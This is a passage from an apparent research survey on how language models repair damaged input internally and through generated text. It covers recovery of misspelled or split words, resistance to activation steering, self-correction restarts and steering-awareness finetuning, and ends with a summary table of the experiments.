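The damaged words provide better evidence of restoration. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that Llama2-7B normally stores as one token, which usually split them into several. They then checked whether the vector at the last token was closer to the embedding of the correct word than to any other token's. About 40% of the words passed this test at the best layer, and 66% passed in at least one layer. For correctly spelled words that the researchers had split into several tokens, the figures were over 80% and 93%.

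The surrounding text seems to contribute little to the recovery of scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and measured the cosine similarity between the scrambled word's last token and the original word at each layer of three Llama models. After the last layer, lightly scrambled words nearly matched the originals, while fully scrambled ones reached only about 0.5. Removing all the context hardly changed these results, so the network must have rebuilt the words mainly from their letters.

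The later layers also use the rebuilt words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models their prompts one character at a time and found between 51% and 97% of the original tokens in the hidden states. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed each original token's direction from its characters' vectors starting in the early layers, but changed little when they started in late layers.

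The share of tokens a model recovers is a poor guide to its robustness. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% and lost 31 to 36 points. Timing may explain part of this, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others after the answer no longer depended on them.

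Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find where Llama2-7B joins the pieces of a word. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". For pairs like this, they copied the second layer's attention output at the shared last piece from the successful run into the failed one. This moved the final vector 53% of the way toward the successful word. The same copy between ordinary two-word phrases moved it only 6% of the way, so the effect is largely specific to joining word pieces.

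The MLP in that layer then combines this signal with the last piece. As Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. If later layers had replaced a half-built word with the nearest stored one, the similarity would have jumped suddenly, although averaging over many words could hide the jump.

Language models routinely join word pieces, since tokenizers split many correctly spelled words too. This may be why models can handle misspellings without special training. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for more specialised parts by switching off the 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B that responded most specifically to typos. Accuracy on prompts with a typo fell from 86% to 73%, but accuracy on clean prompts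 fell by a similar amount, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do not seem to be a separate system for repairing typos.

### Recovery through generated text

All these repairs take place within one forward pass, so only the remaining layers can make them. When a model generates text, it runs another pass for every token and can respond to what it has already written. Choosing a token also removes some noise, because the model reduces its last vector to one vocabulary entry and the next pass starts from that entry's clean embedding. A disturbance that changes the choice becomes part of the text. One too small to do so does not enter the new token's embedding, although attention can still read the disturbed vectors at earlier positions.

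In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions while adding an unrelated SAE direction to the residual stream at every generated token. They set the strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. In one case, a direction for body positions led Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

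The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance and count only explicit restarts that improve the answer. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models each improved theirs in less than 1%. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also differ in architecture and training, and the researchers chose the 70B model's steering layer because it gave clearer results. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses. Steering directions built from Wikipedia articles instead of an SAE gave a similar rate, 3.6%.

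A restart could mean that the network detected the added vector. To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B the opening of one of its off-topic answers and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic words are therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the added vector makes recovery harder.

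On-topic text in the context may not fully explain why a steered model's answers improve. Under steering, answers scored 8.7 on average with no prefix and 30.4 after a clean, on-topic opening, while the text that followed the model's own restarts scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic words account for about half of the improvement. But they took the restarts from episodes that had already ended in a better answer, which favours the restart condition. Generating new continuations from the same restarts would be a fairer comparison.

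Some evidence suggests that specific internal features contribute to recovery. Setting 26 SAE features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features did not lower it. On new questions, the same intervention lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three responses in 240. Roughly half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so as a group they do not appear to be error detectors.

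Learning to detect a disturbance also does not necessarily help a model resist it. *Steering Awareness* finetuned models to report injected vectors, and the best model detected 95.5% of them. After finetuning, all five models tested for resistance gave the wrong answer promoted by the steering 4 to 25 percentage points more often than they had before. Part of the increase arose because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which did not count as the promoted answer.

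Models often miss their own mistakes even without steering. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models can correct elsewhere but leave in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often triggers a correction. Under steering, asking Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect, raising its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Recovery through text therefore depends partly on whether the model writes a word that starts a correction.

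The table groups the main experiments by the kind of repair they provide evidence for. None of them compares feature directions with generic directions or tests whether a perturbed representation returns when the same map is applied repeatedly, so they provide no direct evidence of feature-specific correction or attractors.

| Experiment | Damage | Place of recovery | Meaning of repair supported |
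|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Beck, number sequences | Numbers replaced | Prediction position, one pass | Right answer by another route, probably from intact numbers |
| Garg and Beck, language models | Words deleted, replaced or misspelled, or irrelevant text added | Prediction position, one pass | Right answer, route unknown |
| Labiosa and colleagues, Phi-3.5 | Typos and similar noise | Average over all tokens, one pass | Disturbance that fades, though many answers stay wrong |
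| Kaplan and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | Letters changed or scrambled | Last piece of the damaged word, one pass | Disturbance that fades as the word's identity returns, often incompletely |
| Yang and colleagues | Words split into characters | The word's characters, one pass | Return of the word's identity, which later layers use |
| *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* | Unrelated vector added at every token | Generated text, many passes | Right answer by another route |
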